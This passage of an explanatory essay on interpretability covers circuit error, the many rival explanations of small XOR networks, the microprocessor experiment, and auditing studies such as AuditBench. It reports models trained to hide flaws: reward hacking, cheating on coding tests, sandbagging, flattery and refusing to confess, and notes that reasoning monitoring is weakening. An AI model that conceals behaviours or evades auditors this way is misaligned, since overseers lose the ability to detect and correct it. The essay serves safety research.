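Researchers can run the same kind of test inside a network, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones. They can make many such swaps and measure how often the network's answer matches the explanation's prediction. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

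An explanation can also be right as far as it goes but leave something out. An auditor might explain the classifier by its first sum alone, which grows with the amount and is higher for new payees. To test this, the auditor can switch off everything that the explanation omits and see how often the answer changes. The result is the circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the part and the whole network agree ÷ inputs tested)

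Without its second sum, the classifier still holds a payment of 9,500 or 8,900 to a new payee when it is the customer's first of the day. It still lets through a payment of 3,000 to a new payee when it is the customer's fifth of the day. But it also lets through a fifth payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee, which the full classifier holds. The reduced and full classifiers agree on three of these four payments, so the circuit error is 0.25.

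The result depends on which inputs the auditor chooses. If the auditor had tested only first payments of the day to new payees, the error would have been zero, because the second sum never changes the decision on those payments.

Even if an explanation scores perfectly on both tests, other explanations may score just as well. The direct way to find out is to search for them.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

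Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carried out this search on networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every possibility. One network had two inner layers of three neurons each. It took two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave the answer 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Programmers call this function XOR and can build it from simpler logical steps in different ways, such as:

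(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right answer for every input but use different intermediate steps. An explanation of the network has to identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

The researchers first tested every part of the network that might do the job alone, and found 85 that did it without error. For each of these parts, they then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of its neurons. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per part.

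They also searched in the other direction, choosing two ways to compute XOR and then looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found matches for both, 159 in all, and all had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Most of the explanations from the two searches contradict one another.

Larger networks had even more explanations, and none of the networks had only one. In networks trained on a single logical function, the first method found a median of 38 explanations for networks with two neurons in each inner layer and 910,000 for those with five.

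Many explanations fit partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added, so testing can't rule out many of them. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A part that can do a job alone may also not be the part that does it in the full network, so a circuit error of zero is only weak evidence that the network uses that circuit. Bigger networks with harder tasks still seem to allow many explanations. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

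They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. This is reasonable as long as the network keeps receiving the kinds of input that researchers have tested. But two explanations of the bank's classifier could make the same predictions for every payment from last month and different ones for a payment that a thief makes tomorrow.

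In these experiments, more than one explanation remained even when only the simplest were kept. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and include evidence that anything it omits makes no difference. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues come close to this standard, but only for very small networks.

### The microprocessor experiment

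Researchers can judge their methods more easily on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and that engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that shows the state of all 3,510 of its transistors.

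Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

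The chip's transistors carry out small steps, such as adding two binary digits, and a particular game may happen to need a particular step when it starts. Removing one transistor did stop Donkey Kong, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to that game.

The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring which regions influence one another found some real connections but missed others. Another picked out signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Students of electrical engineering learn that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next, but none of the methods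 revealed this.

Interpretability researchers can reply that they have much better access to networks than neuroscientists have to brains. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, says that it is much easier to collect data on artificial networks. But Jonas and Kording also had excellent access, since they could record every transistor and remove any of them. A reader with experience in neuroscience raised the same doubt in a comment on Neel Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, saying that many interpretability researchers seem to assume, probably wrongly, that easy access and experiments would have solved neuroscience.

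A better reply is that researchers can intervene in a network more precisely, to test a particular idea. Jonas and Kording removed transistors without any theory of what each one did. They wrote that the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone could guess it, and that the removals might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. The addition network met both conditions, because researchers could recognise the trigonometry in it and it did only one task. A large language model does many tasks with the same weights, and researchers often don't know what method to look for.

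### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can check explanations of a language model against a known answer by training the model to have a hidden flaw, then asking people who don't know about the flaw to find it. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Amodei reports that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

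Other tools from the exercise didn't require looking inside the model. With one, an investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to conceal something in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

An exercise with four teams can't show which tools work best in general, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess.

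The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers usually gave it one other tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
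|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 per cent |
| Continuing pieces of raw text, with help from a second AI model | No | 58.0 per cent |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | No | 53.2 per cent |
| Continuing replies whose first words the investigator chose, with the same help | No | 51.6 per cent |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9 per cent |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 per cent |

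Simple questioning did about as well as many more elaborate methods. The models rarely confessed, but some flattered the investigator agent or promoted themselves in ordinary conversation, so the agent could still recognise the behaviour. The three best tools also worked only with text. They beat ordinary chat because a second AI model supplied many different prompts. Without the second model, the same tools scored about 35 per cent.

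Tools for examining the models' internals helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. One model in this group was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight when it could also see the model's active features, but in 15 with either of two text-based tools.

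Pushing activations towards honesty hindered the agent because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

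A better investigator might have drawn the right conclusion from that feature. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models available by late 2026, so the scores probably understate what the tools can do now. But researchers had deliberately trained each behaviour into a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training.

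A commenter on Nanda's post suspected that experiments like these make text-based methods look better than they are. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a test model, so a commercial model's words may reveal less and its activations relatively more. AuditBench offers some evidence against this. When its models had stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was on average nearly four percentage points lower with tools for inspecting the models' internals than with chat alone. But even this training was much narrower than a commercial model's, so the commenter could still be right.

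In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a different exercise, a game that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

### Whether a search can prove absence

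Investigators in an exercise with a planted flaw can succeed by finding that flaw. A company about to release a model has the harder task of establishing that the model has no hidden flaws. The bank faced the same kind of task when it asked an auditor whether any payment could skip a check.

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually make this possible. He wants a "brain scan" for models that is highly likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In his 2025 essay he bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thinks behaviour is poor evidence about deception, since asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. But he wrote that Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized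 model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the medium-sized model's concepts.

Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, once hoped that interpretability would make safeguards highly reliable. He now argues that people who still hope this see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Its tools make errors, and a network stores many concepts on top of one another. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular idea about a network, but he thinks it would be extremely hard to prove that it contains no circuit for deception, because they could always have missed one. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the network or 99.99 per cent.

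One reader suggested that researchers could avoid this problem if they understood 99.9 per cent of a model, by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that explanations so far had accounted for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had studied. Running only the understood part would also remove much of what the model had learned, as happened when Bushnaq and colleagues ran a small language model on only the pieces that their method marked as important. A company would be unlikely to want to sell such a model.

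Nanda and Amodei also have different standards in mind. Nanda tentatively takes high reliability to mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, so Anthropic could reach its goal of detecting most problems and still fall far short of it. Suppose that a check finds 58 per cent of hidden behaviours, the best score in AuditBench, and so misses 42 per cent. If a company had eight such checks and they failed independently of one another, the chance that all of them would miss a given behaviour would be:

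0.42^8 ≈ 0.001

That would meet Nanda's standard, but in practice, checks don't fail independently. In the hardest quarter of AuditBench's models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Training that makes a behaviour hard to find with one tool can evidently make it hard to find with the others.

This supports Nanda's conclusion that interpretability is worth having as one check among several. Its value depends more on whether it finds problems that the other checks miss than on how many it finds. Nanda would combine it with methods such as asking many copies of a model the same questions and looking for inconsistencies, setting traps in which a deceptive model might reveal its deception, and having a second model read the first one's visible reasoning (the text it writes while working on a problem).

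Nanda has since changed his research to match. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it could test on current ones. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the technique that Pálsson and Björnsson used on Stockfish's network. But when a reader of his post mentioned a probe that detected deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, he replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations and on new generations of models.

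OpenAI took a similar view of monitoring in the system card describing the safety testing of its 2026 model Astra. The blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card as saying that the main protection against harm from a misaligned model is the model's own alignment, and that "There is no substitute for this." OpenAI values monitoring mainly because it makes more of a model's misbehaviour visible. A company that took this view of interpretability would use it to look for problems, but would not treat finding none as proof that a model was safe.

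Visible reasoning has so far been one of the most useful things to monitor, and in 2025 Nanda thought that reading it was probably a better first choice than interpretability. He accepted that the text can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but expected models to need it for intermediate steps when a task was at the limit of their ability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. In December 2026, AISI judged that other methods, including interpretability, could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.
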